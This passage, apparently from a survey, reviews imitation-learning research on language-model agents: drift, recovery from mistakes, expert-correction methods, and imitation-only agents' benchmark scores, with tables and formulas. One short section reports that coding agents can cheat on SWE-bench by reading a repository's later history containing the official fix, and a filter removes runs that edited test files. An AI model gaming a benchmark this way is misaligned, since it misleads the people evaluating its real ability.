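Later experiments judge recovery by whether the model reaches the right answer after a mistake. Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, ran such tests on models trained only to predict the next token. They used 40 snapshots of OLMo-2, an open family of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, saved after 38 billion to 6 trillion training tokens. These models learned strictly by imitation, but they answered questions and did not use tools.

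In the first test, Shah and colleagues gave the model a question and reasoning that contained a planted mistake. For school mathematics problems, they changed a starting number or an arithmetic operation, removed a step, or added a needless one, and kept only the versions that led to a wrong answer. They then added "Wait," to the end and let the model continue. The second test used the model's own faulty reasoning on questions it had answered wrongly. The questions covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

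In one example, a 32-billion-parameter snapshot had to find an input that would make a short Python function return a given two-word string. The function reversed the order of the words, but the model answered with the target string itself. After the word "Wait," it wrote that its answer was wrong and then gave the words in the opposite order.

Across 240 combinations of snapshot and question set, the models corrected at least one planted mistake in 231 and at least one of their own in 154. One correction is weak evidence, since the largest set had 9,070 items. The trend with training is stronger evidence. Accuracy after planted mistakes rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the six sets. For the models' own mistakes, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.69. The test on their own mistakes is harder by design because it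 includes only questions that every snapshot of the same size had got wrong.

Noticing a mistake turned out to be a separate skill from fixing it. On one of the mathematics sets, Shah and colleagues compared three endings to the faulty reasoning: nothing, "Wait,", and "Wait, I made a mistake". Models did best with the third and worst with the first. Accuracy after a plain "Wait," followed a simple formula:

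$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = r \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{told}} + (1-r) \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$$

$r$ is how often the model wrote that something was wrong, $\text{acc}_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy when the text admits the mistake, and $\text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$ is its accuracy when it continues without mentioning one. To take an invented example, if a model flags 30% of its mistakes and is right in 60% of those cases and 10% of the others, it scores 25%. It could more than double its score by flagging every mistake, without getting any better at arithmetic.

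For an agent, the formula implies that feedback from the environment could help a lot. No one adds "Wait," during a real run, but a failed test or an error message may have the same effect. If a mistake produces no such signal, like reading the wrong file, the agent has to notice it on its own.

Shah and colleagues also found evidence against recovery. They gave the models reasoning that contained a mistake, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the right answer and to the wrong answer that followed from the mistake. The models favored the wrong answer, which was the more consistent continuation of the text. This preference weakened with training and nearly vanished in some snapshots of the largest model, but it didn't reverse.

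Web text contains both corrected and uncorrected mistakes, so a model that predicts it well will sometimes correct a mistake and sometimes build on it. Forum replies and errata correct earlier text, and in some worked solutions the writer spots a slip and goes back. In many other documents, nobody notices the slip and the conclusion follows from it. In Spencer and colleagues' terms, web text resembles the "Goldilocks" regime, but its coverage of mistakes is uneven. For example, chess books almost never report the capture of a queen that is still on the board. A model that makes this mistake has seen few examples of recovering from it, and may continue as if the queen were gone.

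Developers can deliberately add examples of recovery to the recordings. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports an experiment on recorded reasoning in which the writer repeatedly stops to check or reconsider. The experimenters cut the recordings after one to six of these reflections and fine-tuned models on each version, using the same total number of training tokens. Models trained on recordings with more reflection gave more accurate answers, but also much longer ones, so the gain could come from extra working as well as from repaired mistakes. The fine-tuning was pure imitation, although the expert that produced the recordings may have learned to reflect through training with rewards.

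Training after the imitation stage can also make a model more fragile. *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon* (2025) reports that aligned models, meaning those trained further to behave as assistants, commit early to one way of answering. Forcing such a model to use a token other than its first choice partway through an answer sharply reduced its accuracy. These models were not trained by imitation alone, so the result doesn't show how a purely behavior-cloned model would react.

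Recovery is harder to attribute to the model when an agent uses tools, because the surrounding software, or *harness*, may retry failed commands, restore files or remind the model of its goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, concludes that control of execution increasingly relies on the harness and that the harness's contribution is hard to separate from the model's. It also finds that no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks get longer.

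### A controlled study of long plans

In experiments on pretrained models, nobody knows exactly which mistakes and corrections were in the training data. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* by training models from random weights on artificial tasks. The model starts with a set of materials, some of them useless, and must combine them over several turns to make a target item. The rules for combining materials are invented, so the model has to learn them from the recordings it is trained on. Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, middle tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks 9 or more, with a limit of 20 turns. In the first of the study's three stages, the models were trained only by imitation.

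Recordings of short tasks alone taught the models almost nothing about longer ones. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded.

| Recordings in training | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks only | 90% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Short tasks, plus 5% of the middle ones | 93% | 45% | 0.8% |
| All short and middle tasks | 98% | 88% | 1.7% |
| All short and middle tasks, plus half of the long ones | 98% | 88% | 75% |

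Drift can't explain this pattern. If a model that solves 88% of middle tasks failed only because small errors add up, it should solve about 77% of tasks twice as long, but it solved almost none. It seems not to have learned how to plan at that depth. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover task lengths absent from training either. Encouragingly for imitation, only a few longer recordings were needed to improve results at middle length.

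When Dang and colleagues trained terminal agents on a stronger model's runs, using all of the long continuations did not consistently improve reliability. They had more success training first on the early part of every run, then adding the later parts only for runs where the partly trained model already assigned those parts high probability. This selection leaves out the hardest continuations, which may be the ones the model could learn the most from.

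Men and colleagues also compared recordings that included the expert's reasoning with recordings that contained only the actions. The reasoning named the goal, recalled the rule and worked back to the available materials. Models that learned from it had success rates 46 percentage points higher on long tasks and 9 points higher on short ones. This supports the earlier worry about recordings that leave out the expert's reasoning, although the reasoning here was short and followed a template.

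They then mixed in poor recordings, in which the expert picked materials without working out a plan. The average success rate over the three task lengths was 79% with four good reasoning templates and no poor ones, 26% with four good and four poor, and 15% with four good and eight poor. With four of each, the model solved 68% of short tasks, 9% of medium ones and 1% of long ones.

Men and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors that accumulate step by step, but the decline is steeper than a constant error rate would produce. At a constant rate, a model that solves 68% of three-step tasks would solve about 41% of seven-step tasks and 17% of fourteen-step tasks. The turn limit may account for part of the difference. A wrong combination wastes a turn, and a model has 17 turns to spare on a three-step task but only 6 on a fourteen-step one. Men and colleagues measured success rates, not errors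 per step, so it isn't possible to tell from their results how much of the decline comes from having fewer turns to recover and how much from a rising error rate.

In the second stage, they trained the models on their own attempts, either with a teacher's guidance at every token (on-policy distillation) or with a reward for success at the end. Models that had learned only from good recordings gained nothing, as their success rates changed by between −1.7 and +0.1 percentage points. The model trained on equal numbers of good and poor templates improved from 26% to between 36% and 43%. With twice as many poor templates as good ones, the teacher's guidance raised success from 15% to about 34%, while rewards helped only when the practice tasks were short. Even after this practice, the models trained partly on poor templates stayed far below the 79% that imitating good recordings alone had given.

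## Coding agents compared: plain imitation against expert corrections

Men and colleagues controlled every recording their models learned from, but they had to use artificial tasks. Two other groups have compared plain cloning with DAgger-like training on agents that repair real software. Both groups rely mainly on the same benchmark, which also has faults.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real issues in public code repositories. The agent gets the repository and the issue text, and it can search files, edit code and run commands before it submits a patch. The task counts as resolved only if the patch passes hidden tests. Human reviewers checked the issue descriptions and the tests. An agent's *resolve rate* is the share of tasks it resolves.

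However, some of the tests are wrong. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct patches. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Both faults make it hard to measure an agent's absolute skill. They matter less for comparing students that start from the same base model, because those students face the same broken tests and have seen the same problems.

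Scores also vary between laboratories. Lauffer and colleagues reran a published model with 32 billion parameters and got 36.4%, while its developers had reported 40.2%, a difference of 19 tasks. Li and colleagues couldn't build 34 of the tasks on their machines, so their scores cover only the other 466. At a resolve rate of 36% on 500 tasks, the standard error from chance alone is about 2 percentage points, so a gap of three or four points between agents from different papers means little.

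### How far a cloned agent drifts

Lauffer and colleagues tried to measure covariate shift before trying to fix it. They used two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both trained to clone Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They picked ten software-repair problems at random and collected 50 runs from each student and from Claude.

At every turn, they passed the full history of each run through an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers (4,096 in this case) so that similar texts get similar lists. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the student's histories at that turn and another to Claude's, and computed the *Fréchet distance* between the two:

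$$d^2 = \lVert m_S - m_E \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_E - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m_S$ and $m_E$ are the average embeddings of the student's and the expert's histories, and $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_E$ describe how the histories spread around those averages. The distance is zero when the two distributions match.

The distance from Claude's runs dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. In a control comparison between random groups of Claude's own runs, the distance stayed low throughout, so the rise doesn't come merely from runs spreading out as they get longer. A second measure of distance gave a similar curve.

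This is good evidence that cloned students and their expert reach different states, but it is little evidence that this hurts performance. Lauffer remarks in a blog post about the work, *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, that the 7B and 32B students diverged from Claude by very similar amounts. Yet the 7B student has a published resolve rate of 15.2%, while the 32B student scored 36.4% in the rerun. If drift by this measure determined success, their scores should have been much closer.

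The measure has other weaknesses. A history only grows, so if the student opens a different file at turn 5, that difference is still in the text at turn 30, even if every later action matches what Claude would have done. The control may also be too strict. Lauffer and colleagues generated the runs with very little randomness, so Claude nearly repeated itself, whereas two equally good engineers would probably differ a good deal. Because runs end at different times, the comparison at turn 40 presumably covers only the longest runs, which for the students include those that got stuck.

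### Handing the run to the expert

For their expert corrections, Lauffer and colleagues picked a handover turn between 0 and 30, kept only runs that passed their tests, and threw out any run the student submitted before Claude took over.

With DAgger, the expert would instead give one action at every state the student reaches. Lauffer gives two reasons for not doing this with language models. First, a single corrective action can't be tested, because the tests need a finished patch. Second, it takes more computation. A language model normally stores its intermediate calculations for text it has already read and reuses them on the next turn, but an expert that answers afresh at every state has to recompute them each time. With a single handover, the expert reads the student's history once.

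In exchange, the method loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because part of every history still comes from the expert. Lauffer and colleagues also gathered corrections in only one round, so as training changes the student's behavior, the recorded histories become less like the ones it would produce.

The handovers also give a rough idea of how often a better agent can recover from the student's mistakes. On 2,308 training tasks that Claude was known to be able to solve, 62.3% of the handover runs passed, while the student working alone passed about 36% of the time on tasks from the same collection. A better agent could therefore repair many of the student's bad starts. The student's mistakes may have caused some of the remaining failures, but Claude might also have failed some of these tasks on a second try from the beginning, which nobody measured.

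The 32B student began at 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified, after cloning 2,000 of Claude's trajectories. The table shows what further training did.

| Further training data for the 32B student | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 cloned trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 cloned trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 cloned trajectories | 40.0% |
| As in the row above, but without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |
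| As in the 40.0% row, but also training on the student's own turns | 31.8% |

The second and fourth rows are the cleanest comparison, because both students trained on about 3,000 extra trajectories. Replacing roughly a third of the cloned data with corrections raised the number of resolved tasks from 180 to 200. The strength of that evidence depends on how many tasks only one of the two models resolved. If the model trained with corrections resolved 60 tasks that the other missed, and missed 40 that the other resolved, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Each result also appears to come from one training run.

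Other results support this effect. The student trained on 961 corrections and 961 cloned trajectories resolved 23 more tasks than one trained on 2,000 cloned trajectories. Corrections also beat cloning in the 7B experiments, where the expert was a 32B clone of Claude instead of Claude itself. The 7B student's score rose from 13.3% to 17% on SWE-bench Lite, another test set of the same kind.

If corrections work by covering states where the student has drifted, later handovers should help more. Lauffer and colleagues split the corrections into three groups by handover turn and combined 372 from each group with 372 cloned trajectories. Students trained on handovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 scored 31%, 32.4% and 32.6%, compared with 31.2% before this training. Scores rose with later handovers, as the theory predicts, but the best and worst differed by only 8 tasks. The datasets were probably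 too small for this test to settle the question.

### Loops and the student's own successes

The last two rows of the table concern the quality of the student's own behavior. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the 32B student on its own turns as well as Claude's, the resolve rate fell to 31.8%, erasing almost the entire gain. At 7B, including the student's turns made no difference.

They also trained students using only the student's own runs that passed all the tests. This had little or no effect at 7B and severely lowered performance at 32B. A run can pass its tests and still be a bad example. An agent that reads the same file twenty times may still fix an easy bug, and each of those twenty file views then becomes a training example. Since the views are nearly identical, they all push the weights the same way.

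Lauffer and colleagues removed any run that took the same action three times in a row or issued more than about twenty consecutive file-reading commands. For the 32B model, this removed only 45 runs (3.6%), but leaving them in lowered the resolve rate by 3.6 points. For the 7B model, it removed 8.5% of runs and raised the resolve rate by 6 points.

The rule may also have had a drawback. In the yamllint run, the student viewed files on more than twenty consecutive turns, so the run as printed would apparently fail the test. The filter tends to remove such runs, in which an expert rescues a thoroughly lost student, even though they are the best examples of recovery a student could get.

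The failure analysis fits this suspicion. Lauffer and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, read the last 20 turns of each unresolved run and assign a cause. In one run from the sample output, which concerned date arithmetic in the web framework Django, the agent found the right function name and then repeatedly opened the same two database files without editing either. The reported percentages imply that about 40 of the starting student's runs ended in loops without a patch. The number was about 28 after 3,000 more cloned trajectories and 28 or 29 after training with corrections.

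Plain cloning thus reduced the loops, and corrections didn't reduce them further. The extra 20 tasks must have come mainly from better patches, since the number of runs that ended without any patch hardly differed between the two students. This fits poorly with the simple account that cloned agents fail because they get lost and corrections teach them to recover. A model did the classifying, though, and the counts are small.

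### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. The student models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. They trained on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real repository issues with tests, and held back another 100 for evaluation.

In their main method, a random draw decides at each turn whether the teacher or the student acts. The teacher writes the training label in either case. Training took five rounds of 512 tasks, and the teacher's share of the turns in round $i$ was

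$$\beta_i = \max(0.6,\ 1.0 - 0.2(i-1))$$

which gives 100%, 80% and then 60% for the last three rounds. The student therefore never controlled more than 40% of the turns. This has a consequence for what the training data can cover. When the teacher acts on 60% of turns, the student's stretches of control last 1.7 turns on average, and the chance that it controls any given ten turns in a row is about 1 in 10,000. The data shows the student how to continue after a misstep or two. It contains almost nothing like turn 25 of the yamllint run.

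In a second version, the student controls the first part of the run, up to 40 turns, and the teacher finishes it. Li and colleagues name this version after AggreVaTe, a later method that builds on DAgger. Unlike Lauffer and colleagues, they also train on the teacher's labels for the states in the student's part.

They compared both versions with three other ways of training the same students.

- **Supervised fine-tuning** is plain cloning of the teacher's successful runs.
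- **GRPO** is a form of reinforcement learning. The student attempts each task eight times, and training favors the attempts that did better than the rest of the group.
- **On-policy distillation** lets the student act alone and has the teacher grade every token the student wrote. The weight on a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's, so tokens that the teacher finds likelier than the student does become more common.

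On-policy distillation covers all the states the student reaches, but the teacher never demonstrates what it would have done in them. It also needs the teacher's probabilities, which developers of closed models mostly don't release. And a weak student fails at first, so the teacher's early grading goes to attempts that don't solve the task.

| Training | 4B, SWE-Gym holdout | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, SWE-Gym holdout | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
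|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5% | 11.2% | 2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 8% | 11.6% | 4% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15% | 22.9% | 12% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16% | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% |
| Student first, teacher finishes | 16% | 24.5% | 17% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixture | 17% | 27.3% | 19% | 29.8% |

The turn-by-turn mixture did best in every column. On SWE-bench Verified, it beat plain cloning by 4.4 points at 4B and 6.4 points at 8B, or about 20 and 30 tasks out of 466. The holdout has only 100 tasks, so each difference there is only a few tasks.

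Most of the improvement over the base models came from cloning alone, which doubled the 4B model's score and tripled the 8B model's. Much of that gain came from learning to finish and submit a patch, which the 4B model did on 52% of tasks before cloning and 98% after.

The reinforcement learning baseline is a weak test of reinforcement learning because Li and colleagues ran it on 293 tasks, with students that started out solving very few. When all eight attempts at a task fail, none is better than the others, so the student learns nothing from them.

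Two results in the table count against drift being the students' main problem. On-policy distillation trains entirely on the student's own states, yet at 4B it resolved only about two more tasks than cloning. The handover version exposes the student to much deeper drift than the turn-by-turn mixture, yet it scored lower at both sizes. Li and colleagues attribute the first result to the slow start, and they found that the distilled student did lag well behind early in training. The second could be chance, since it rests on about a dozen tasks at each size.

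The amount of data also differed. The teacher attempted all 2,338 training tasks, but only 684 of its runs passed, so the cloned students learned from 684 runs. The mixed-control students had up to 2,560 runs, including many that failed, because Li and colleagues required only a valid patch. To account for this, they compared the 4B students at equal numbers of "effective samples". On a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, plain cloning peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19%, while the mixture reached 26%. This comparison is fairer, but the final gap is only seven tasks. Any advantage could also come from training on 2,560 different situations instead of repeating 684 runs.

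Li and colleagues measured drift in a way that is closer to the theory. They let each 4B student attempt 100 tasks and, at every token, compared its probabilities with the teacher's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c)}{\pi_e(y \mid c)}\right]$$

Here $c$ is a context from one of the student's own runs, $y$ ranges over the possible next tokens, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_e$ the teacher. This is the *reverse KL divergence*, which serves as $\epsilon'$, the student's error on its own states. For the cloned student, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then slowly rose to 0.126. For the students trained on mixed control, it stayed near 0.10.

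Li and colleagues interpret the rebound as covariate shift. They may be right, but they don't report the divergence on the teacher's states. A student trained too long on the same 684 runs could also rebound because it starts to memorize them and gets worse on all new text, including the teacher's. He and colleagues used the ratio of the two errors in their exposure bias experiments for this reason. Li and colleagues also report only one average per student, which can't show whether the divergence grows from turn to turn.

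Even the lowest of these figures, 0.10 per token, adds up to a divergence of 500 over a run of 5,000 generated tokens. Under Foster and colleagues' theory, a divergence that large means the student's runs and the teacher's have practically nothing in common, so the theory guarantees nothing about the student's performance. The students still resolved more than a quarter of the tasks, because most of the divergence is in wording and order of work, which the tests don't check.

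Li and colleagues had a language model classify the 4B students' failures. Among patches that were submitted but failed, syntax and runtime errors made up 20.3% for the cloned student and 15.9% for the turn-by-turn mixture. They also report that the mixture had fewer repetitive loops among runs without a patch, 22.7% against 30.5%. The loop figures are hard to interpret because the cloned student's submission rate leaves only about 11 runs without a patch, but one cause listed for that group has a share of 0.5%, which is less than one run.

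### Recovery examples outside software repair

Agents that shop, fill in web forms or test hardware designs have shorter tasks than coding agents, and some experiments on them isolate recovery from errors better than the coding experiments do.

*Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses WebShop, a simulated online store with over a million real product listings. One task asked for a black wall lamp for under $100. In an expert run, an older OpenAI model clicked on a table lamp by mistake, noticed, and went back to the search page. The student, an 8B model cloned from GPT-4, could solve the task when it started from the beginning, but it failed to go back when it was placed on the page for the wrong lamp.

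This covariate shift visibly hurt the student just one click away from a path it knew. The reason is probably how developers filter data. GPT-4 succeeded on only about 36% of WebShop tasks, and a run with a mistake in it is more likely to fail, so keeping only the successful runs discards many examples of recovery, along with most of the hard tasks. Spencer and colleagues' "Goldilocks" regime depends on an expert that sometimes drifts and returns, and a pass/fail filter moves the data away from that regime.

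However, cloning all the expert's runs is worse than cloning only the successful ones. Students won 37.2% of WebShop tasks when trained on all the runs and 46.4% when trained on only the successes. In ScienceWorld, a text-based environment for science experiments with about 20 steps per task, the figures were 53.0% and 61.0%.

Lan and colleagues tried to salvage the useful parts of failed expert runs by starting the student from several evenly spaced points in each one. If the student succeeded from a point, they treated the expert's actions up to there as helpful and trained on them. If it succeeded from one point but failed from the next, the expert had probably made a harmful move in between, so they looked for a successful continuation from the bad position to teach the student to recover.

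This raised the win rate to 58.4% on WebShop, or 62.0% with the addition of failed runs from a weaker and cheaper expert. The best competing method, which had the student practise each task six times and trained it on its own successes, reached 53.6%. On ScienceWorld, the scores were 68.5% and 62.5%. The fair comparison on WebShop is 58.4% against 53.6%, since both used the same expert data and number of attempts. All of these students learned partly from their own attempts, so none is imitation-only.

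The competing method, which trains on the student's own successes, scored 7 points higher than plain cloning on WebShop and 1.5 points higher in ScienceWorld. So self-generated successes don't always cause the damage that Lauffer and colleagues saw. WebShop runs average about eight steps, which leaves little room for the long file-reading loops that can appear in software runs that pass their tests.

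Cloned agents can fail for reasons other than drift. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents* (2024), Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues trained an 8B model on successful runs by two larger models. The tasks came from WorkArena, which tests routine work on a business platform, such as filling in forms, and from a simpler benchmark. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. On familiar kinds of WorkArena task, the version of the model that was worst at predicting the larger models' actions was the best at completing the tasks.

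They suggest two causes, covariate shift and the loss of reasoning skills the model had before fine-tuning. No experiment separated the two, but their error analysis favors the second. On unfamiliar tasks, one student did best after 5,120 training examples, and then its performance collapsed. By 10,240 examples it had stopped writing out any reasoning. In one task, every run began with a click on the same button, whose label came from an example in the prompt. Earlier mistakes can't explain that click, because it was the agent's first action.

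The clearest measurement of recovery comes from hardware testing. Engineers test a chip design in simulation with a *testbench*, a program that feeds inputs to the design, and track its coverage, or how much of the design those inputs exercise. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to write testbenches. The model writes a first draft, receives the simulator's report and can then revise the draft up to three times.

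They trained it in three stages. First, it cloned a 30B teacher's drafts and revisions. Then it wrote several drafts itself, and the teacher repaired mainly the worst of them. Finally, it learned from its own best repairs. A test counted as passed if coverage reached a threshold set by human experts. The last column below is the net gain from revising, as a share of the first drafts that failed.

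| Model | First draft passes | Passes after three revisions | Failed drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B teacher | 29.6% | 63.9% | 49% |
| 4B student, untrained | 13.7% | 28.4% | 17% |
| After cloning the teacher | 45.5% | 60.2% | 27% |
| After teacher repairs of its own drafts | 48.7% | 67.0% | 36% |
| After its own repairs | 48.2% | 69.2% | 41% |

Cloning, helped by a filter that kept only the teacher's good work, taught the student to write much better first drafts than the teacher's. The student remained weak at fixing a bad draft. The two later stages hardly changed the first drafts but increased by about half the share of failures that the student repaired. The gain therefore came in states that the student's own mistakes created, as the theory of covariate shift predicts.

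More training data could explain part of this, but when Zhang and colleagues held the amount of data and the number of simulator runs equal, the student still learned more when the teacher repaired the student's drafts than when the teacher repaired its own. The main limitation is that three revisions leave little time for errors to compound.

The paper also describes a way to avoid some drift without any training. The agent sees only the current testbench and the latest simulator report, not its earlier attempts, so it can't accumulate a misleading history. The teacher passed 63.9% of tasks this way and 59.5% with its full history, while the untrained student did equally well either way. The method suits testbenches because the file contains all the progress so far, but a coding agent still looking for a bug would forget where it had already looked.

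### An experiment that would measure the growth

These experiments give fair evidence that corrections from the student's own states help, usually by a few points. They don't show how the harm from drift grows with task length, because neither Lauffer and colleagues nor Li and colleagues break down their resolve rates by length. The same overall score is consistent with very different kinds of growth, as an example with three imaginary students shows.

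| Imaginary student | 20 turns | 40 turns | 80 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a fatal error on 1% of turns, at any point in the run | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| Fatal error rate starts near zero and rises by 0.05 points per turn | 90% | 66% | 19% |
| Goes off course on 5% of turns, with a 10% chance per turn of getting back | 68% | 67% | 67% |

All three students would score about the same on a benchmark whose tasks take around 40 turns, as many on SWE-bench Verified do. Only the second student's errors compound as the classic theory describes. If a correction method raised any of the three scores by four points at 40 turns, the gain would not show which student it had helped.

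Sorting existing runs by length wouldn't solve the problem. Runs are often long because the agent got lost, so their length is partly a result of failing. Sorting by how long the expert took is better, but tasks that take an expert longer are usually also harder at every step.

A cleaner design would build long tasks out of short ones. An agent could try to fix one, two, four or eight unrelated bugs from the same repository in a single session, with tests scoring each bug separately. The order would be random, so later bugs would be no harder on average than earlier ones. As a control, the same agent would also try to fix each bug in a fresh session. If accumulated history does harm, the fix rate should fall with a bug's position in the long session but stay level when the same bugs are attempted in fresh sessions.

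A comparison of the two training methods would be meaningful only if both students had the same per-step error. The developer could train the cloned student and the corrected student until they predict the expert's actions equally well on held-out expert runs of the same length. Otherwise, a corrected student that was simply more skilled would appear to drift less. Detecting a fall in the fix rate from 60% to 50% between the first and eighth bugs would take nearly 400 sessions per student, which is feasible at the scale of the studies above.

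A second comparison would separate drift from difficulty with long inputs. Halfway through a session, the student could continue from either its own history or an expert's history of the same length, with the same bugs already fixed in both. If it does equally badly from both, it has trouble with long contexts, and corrections aimed at covariate shift won't fix that. If it does well from the expert's history and badly from its own, its earlier behavior is causing the problem, and the gap at successive positions would show how the harm grows with length.

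## Scores of agents trained by imitation alone

The correction experiments trained each student on at most a few thousand recorded runs. Other developers have focused on plain imitation with more or better recordings, and their agents score well above those students. A student that only copies will rarely solve tasks its teacher fails. If drift sets a ceiling, students should therefore keep scoring below their teachers on the same tasks, however large the students are and however much data they get.

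### Software repair

In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far supervised fine-tuning alone could go. They collected about 32,000 tasks, 18,400 from real issues and 13,700 made by inserting bugs into working code. Their teacher was Qwen3-Coder, an open coding model with 480 billion parameters. They kept 14,100 of its runs that passed every test and another 4,000 that found the right file but didn't fix the bug. Adding the failed runs raised the 8B student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.0% to 42.2%.

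One change to the training loss is directly relevant to drift. The teacher's runs contain mistakes, such as requesting lines past the end of a file, and plain cloning teaches the student to repeat them. Tao and colleagues kept these mistakes in the history but excluded them from the loss, so the student learns what the teacher did after a mistake without learning to make one. This raised the score by 2.0 points at 8B and 2.2 at 32B, or about ten tasks. Similarly, Lauffer and colleagues found that training on the student's own turns eliminated most of the gain from corrections.

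Agents can also cheat by reading a repository's later history, which contains the official fix. The 32B student scored 57.6% with access to that history and 52.6% without it. Many papers report scores without stating whether the agent had such access, so a five-point difference between two papers may not reflect a difference in ability.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, used the same teacher but had it fix most bugs without being able to run the project's code. Setting up a repository so that its tests run is slow and often fails, so skipping this step let them draw on 150,000 pull requests (proposed changes to public repositories). The teacher produced 300,000 runs, typically of 10 to 30 turns. A second round of training used 13,200 runs of 20 to 60 turns in which the teacher could run code.

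The filtering rules removed runs that broke the ban on execution, hit the step limit, changed nothing, edited test files or misused the tools. They kept runs that failed their task, so the resulting agent, SWE-Hero, is a good example of pure imitation. A 32B student scored 62.2% with the reading-only round of training and 55.7% without it. Although all the recordings were in Python, the gap was larger on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in other programming languages, where the scores were 44.1% and 30.8%.

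Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Next*, worked on a smaller scale with a stricter filter. They tested 102,582 past changes from almost 4,000 repositories and kept the 2,308 that made a failing test pass and broke no other. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini attempted the resulting tasks in at most 40 steps per run, and 3,693 successful runs went into training. In some of these runs, the teacher recovered after tests failed.

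In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) cloned two other open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, before applying reinforcement learning. They had the teachers try each task several times and dropped the tasks that the teachers always solved or always failed. This selection raised the 32B student's score from 54.2% to 57.8%.

The highest score from imitation alone is 74.3% on SWE-bench Verified, from the larger of NVIDIA's models, which has 120 billion parameters. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) started from pretrained models that had not been tuned to follow instructions. They added a stage called midtraining, which taught the models to predict whole repositories, pull requests and build logs. Recorded agent runs made up 10% to 15% of the midtraining text. They then used supervised fine-tuning on agent data, and no stage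 used rewards. The same model scored 72.9% without midtraining.

### Terminals and graphical interfaces

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line work such as resolving software dependencies and debugging. For *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), Yang, Tao and colleagues turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks, picked 8,100 that all four of their teacher models had solved, and trained copies of the same student model on each teacher's runs. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports a 27B student trained on 32,000 runs that had passed a verifier, and *SETA* (2026) lists an 8B student trained on more than 254,000. On the older Terminal-Bench 1.0, a 32B student in *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) scored 20 points higher than a model seven times its size that had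 not been behavior-cloned.

Agents that work through a screen are also trained by imitation. Microsoft's *Fara-7B* (2025) trained on 1.8 million samples, including recordings from a multi-agent system. For its successor, *Fara-1.5* (2026), the core recordings had to pass three verifiers. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests software work through a graphical interface, fine-tuning tripled a 27B model's score, though each task got only one attempt.

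The table collects the scores. Where a base model's score is available, it comes before the arrow.

| Student | Test | Teacher and its own score | Recorded runs | Selection | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego 8B | SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-Coder 480B, 69.6% | 18,100, about 62 turns each | passed tests, plus 4,000 near misses | 7.6% → 42.2% |
| SWE-Lego 32B | SWE-bench Verified | as above | as above | as above | 23.2% → 52.6% |
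| SWE-Hero 7B | SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-Coder 480B, 69.6% | 300,000 of 10–30 turns, 13,200 of 20–60 | rules on conduct, no test filter | 1.0% → 52.7% |
| SWE-Hero 14B | SWE-bench Verified | as above | as above | as above | 4.0% → 60.8% |
| SWE-Hero 32B | SWE-bench Verified | as above | as above | as above | 6.2% → 62.2% |
| SWE-Next 7B | SWE-bench Verified | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 70.6% in another harness; GPT-5-mini | 3,700, at most 40 turns | passed tests | 1.8% → 17.4% |
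| SWE-Next 14B | SWE-bench Verified | as above | as above | as above | 4.0% → 30.0% |
| SWE-Master 32B, before rewards | SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 | about 12,600, at most 100 turns | passed tests, middling difficulty | 6.2% → 57.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | SWE-bench Verified | several models | 100 billion tokens | highest-quality runs | 74.3% |
| Terminal-Lego 32B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 39.3% | 8,100, about 7 turns | passed tests | 20.6% |
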